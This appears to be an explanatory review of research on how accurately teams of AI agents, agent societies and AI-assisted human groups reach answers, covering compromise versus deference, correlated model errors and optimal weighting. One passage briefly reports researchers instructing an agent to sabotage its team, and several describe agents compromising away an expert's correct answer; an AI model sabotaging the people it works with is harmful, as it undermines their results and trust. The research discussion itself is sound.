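| Yacht fire | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
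| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

On the two survival tasks, naming the expert made almost no difference. Discussion alone doesn't explain the errors, because four agents that all had the expert information did about as well as a single agent.

On the Moon and student president tasks, teams fell further behind their expert when non-experts compromised more, and did better when non-experts deferred more. In one Moon discussion, the expert explained that a portable heater should stay low on the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their spacesuits controlled the temperature. Another agent called these valid points but proposed eighth place as a compromise. In further tests with teams of two and eight, larger teams fell further behind their expert on all three tasks.

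Compromise had one advantage, which was that the result hardly suffered when the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team.

Averaging with an expert isn't always a mistake. Suppose the expert's average squared error is V, each of three other members' is U, and all four make independent errors. The squared error of their plain average is then

(V + 3U)/16,

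which is smaller than V as long as U is less than 5V. If the three others all make identical mistakes, the average has a squared error of (V + 9U)/16, and U has to be below about 1.7V. The non-experts on the Moon task were in a position more like the second one, since they had no special information and often ran on the same model.

The quiz team therefore fails when members discard independent judgements that could have corrected the captain, whereas the AI team fails when it gives weight to members who have little to add. Weighted votes would avoid both failures, but the agents didn't use them.

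### Questions with no halfway answer

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of four different models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. In these tests, the best-informed agent could change from question to question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Team after discussion | Team told whom to trust | Best member alone | At least one member right |
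|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 83 | 86 | 86 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73 | 76 | 83 | 78 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 44 | 51 | 60 | 52 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14 | 28 | 36 | 29 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 61 | 63 | 75 | 73.5 | 79 |

The paper's headline result, that teams fall short by 6.3% to 41.1%, compares the second column with the last. A team could reach the score in the last column only by knowing which member was right on every question. The teams scored within two points of their best member on four benchmarks and 10.5 points below it on MATH-500.

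On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 scored 29% and its three teammates scored 12.5% to 15%. When the four voted without discussion, the team scored half as much as GPT-5 alone. With discussion, it scored almost as much as GPT-5, so the weaker models must often have adopted GPT-5's answers. One likely reason is that a team can't compromise between two different answers to a factual question, as it can when ranking items by putting a heater in eighth place.

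Teams that were told which member to trust on each question beat their best member on four of the five benchmarks. They still deferred too little, since always copying the named member would have earned them roughly the scores in the last column. But the researchers needed the answer key to choose that member, so a real team couldn't get this help.

Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful makes them too agreeable, though they didn't compare these models with versions that lacked this training. Instructions can change the behaviour. An automatic search for better prompts found one that told agents to "copy the expert exactly", which cut the Moon team's error from 23.2 to 16.8. The expert alone had an error of 13.6 in that test.

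### Two million agents, few replies

A much larger group might do better without anyone organising it. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this on MoltBook, a social network where more than two million AI agents post and comment. The researchers' agents, disguised as ordinary members, posted 2,158 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam and waited for replies.

Nobody commented on 98.4% of the questions. Four questions (0.19%) got at least one comment with the right answer, and the discussion as a whole reached the right answer on three (0.14%). GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two of the models that MoltBook's agents most often run on, answered 7.0% and 15.7% correctly on their own.

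This mostly measures how often agents reply, because the single models had to answer every question while the agents could skip questions. On the 35 questions that attracted comments, the society got four right, GPT-5.2 five and Claude Sonnet 4.6 seven, too few to rank them reliably. Still, there was no evidence that the discussions were better than a single model, and about three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant.

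Li and colleagues then made the tasks easier. They posted 103 school maths problems and put the facts needed to solve them in separate comments. Ninety-three of the problems got no reply, but 11 of the 12 attempts at a solution were right. They also started 50 threads in which agents only had to continue a count. Thirty-five got no reply, and only six of the 17 comments on the other 15 gave the correct next number.

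The agents could often combine information when they tried, but a group can't use judgements that its members never form or report. The study gives no reason to think that a million agents that all worked on the same question would fail. Whether they would do much better than one agent depends on how similar their mistakes are.

### What a hundred copies add

Copies of one model have learnt the same things from the same training data. Their answers can differ because each is generated with some randomness, but if the model has learnt something false, most copies will repeat it. Different companies also train their models on overlapping parts of the internet and use similar designs and training methods.

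To see how much this matters, suppose a group has N equally accurate members. Each member's error has variance V, and any two members' errors have correlation r. The variance of the average error is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

(NV + N(N − 1)rV)/N² = V(r + (1 − r)/N).

Only the second term shrinks as the group grows. If r is 0.6, the variance falls to 64% of one member's with ten members and to about 60% with a hundred. With a hundred members, the typical error (the square root of the variance) falls by only 22%, whereas it would fall by 90% if the members were independent. Kohli's number of effective votes is the reciprocal of the share r + (1 − r)/N, so these hundred members are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

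Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both miss a multiple-choice question pick the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this, because when the key is wrong, models that give the right answer are counted as making the same error.

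Majority voting can lose many of the correct answers that individual models give. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Other studies report correlations that can be put directly into the formula. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.77, three models count as about 1.2 independent ones. The 0.77 probably overstates how much the models think alike, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), the correlation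 between the trading calls of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek was 0.96, so the three counted as 1.03 independent voters.

Kohli gave a task to nine AI judges and found that, because their errors were correlated, they were equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. Ten human annotators would be equivalent to about 5.8 on the same task. Asking the AI judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

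Telling copies of a model to think differently doesn't help much either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes giving eight copies different strategies for competition maths, such as working backwards or trying small cases first. Changing the prompts moved the score by at most two points, while using a stronger model raised it by eight.

Mixing different models can help more than using copies of one. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had three models review one another's forecasts before revising their own. Three different models with the same information improved by about 4%, but three copies of one model didn't improve. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) searched for the best team of five forecasts. Grok 4 ranked third on its own, but leaving it out lowered the team's score by 1.7 points on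 a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because the other could take its place. The researchers chose the team and scored it on the same 113 questions, so the exact figures could easily be different on new questions.

### When everyone asks the same AI

People who consult the same AI could come to make the same errors, as copies of a model do. He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tool and Trainer?* with 336 medical trainees in China, who judged whether 30 chest scans showed cancer. An AI gave some trainees its estimate of the risk for each scan. It was right on 25 of the 30 scans, and the researchers warned trainees that it could be wrong. Some had also seen its predictions in a short training session.

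The researchers then calculated how often a majority of three trainees from the same condition would be right.

| Help from the AI | One trainee | Majority of three | Majority of three if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| In training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| During the test only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

With both kinds of help, the average trainee still did slightly worse than the AI, but groups of three did better than it. The groups did better because their members didn't simply copy the AI. They rejected 65.5% of its wrong answers but only 15.5% of its right ones. If they had all deferred to it, every trainee and every group would have scored 83.3%, the same as the AI.

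Shared errors also fell, even though the trainees had a common adviser. When an unaided trainee misread a scan, on average 47 of the 83 others in the same condition misread it too. With both kinds of help, this number was 21. Part of the drop came from trainees making fewer mistakes overall. If mistakes had been spread randomly across scans, the numbers would have been about 27 and 16, so the excess over chance fell from about 20 to about 5. The unaided trainees probably found the same scans confusing, and the AI helped with many of those.

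This is encouraging, but the groups were hypothetical, and the AI made only five mistakes. If the trainees had accepted those mistakes, the majority would have repeated them.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found in experiments that AI advice made people's choices more alike, even though the AI tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, which should have kept those choices different. Most of the tasks had no correct answer, so the choices didn't necessarily get better. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Spiro found no clear sign that ChatGPT's release had pulled the crowd towards AI forecasts, but the study would probably have missed a small effect.

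Consulting the same AI can make each person more accurate but make the group's average less accurate. Suppose 100 people make independent estimates with a typical error of 20, and the AI's typical error is 10. If each person follows Pilgrim and Becker's formula and gives the AI's estimate 80% of the weight, each person's typical error falls to 8.9, and the average of all 100 revised estimates has a typical error of 8.0. The average of their original estimates had a typical error of 20/√100 = 2. Averaging makes the group worse off after consulting the AI because people's independent errors mostly cancel out, but the AI's error is shared by every revised estimate and remains in the average.

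Real people's errors are correlated. If the correlation were 0.2, the average of the original estimates would have a typical error of 9.1, and the AI-assisted average would be slightly better, at 8.2. A suitably weighted average of the AI's estimate and the original average would lower the error to 6.7.

*Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds* proposes such a correction. Forecasters give one estimate before seeing the AI's and another after. The method averages each set of estimates, then moves the second average towards or away from the first to give the AI's information the right weight. In three laboratory experiments, the adjusted average was at least as accurate as the AI alone, the assisted crowd and the unassisted crowd. Like Skipper's remedy, the method works only if people record their own judgements first.

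### When to let the better judge decide

A group should defer completely when its own opinion would add nothing to the judge's. For numerical estimates without a constant bias, this depends on how large the errors are and how much they overlap. Let s be the judge's typical error, t the typical error of the group's average, and r the correlation between the two. The best weight on the group's average is

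w = (s² − rst)/(s² + t² − 2rst).

The weight on the group's own average is zero when r equals s/t. If the judge's typical error is 10 and the group's is 20, the group should keep some weight on its own average when the correlation is below 0.5. At 0.5 it should adopt the judge's estimate. Above 0.5 the formula gives the group's average a negative weight, which would be risky to use unless someone had measured the correlation well.

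A judge can be better than the other members of a group and still not deserve full deference. The AI in the cancer study was better than the average trainee, but trainees could often see where it was wrong, so a group that deferred to it would have lost accuracy. On the Moon task, the expert had the information that the others lacked, so copying the expert would have been close to ideal.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a forecasting tournament about business ventures in which using the predictions of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also worked better than averaging them equally with the best human's. Giving the human's predictions a smaller weight might still have improved on the model alone.

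A group can also defer on only some questions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI beat people by 19 percentage points on average. On the 122 questions where it was least confident, people who saw its two most likely answers got 38.3% right, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone. Asking people about those questions would therefore make little difference to the group's accuracy.

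To decide how much weight to give the judge's answer, a group needs a record of how often the judge and the members have been wrong, and whether they were wrong on the same questions. The group can't collect that record if members always see the judge's answer first. A hospital that normally follows its AI could have doctors read a random sample of scans without it, then compare the doctors' and the AI's readings with the later diagnoses.
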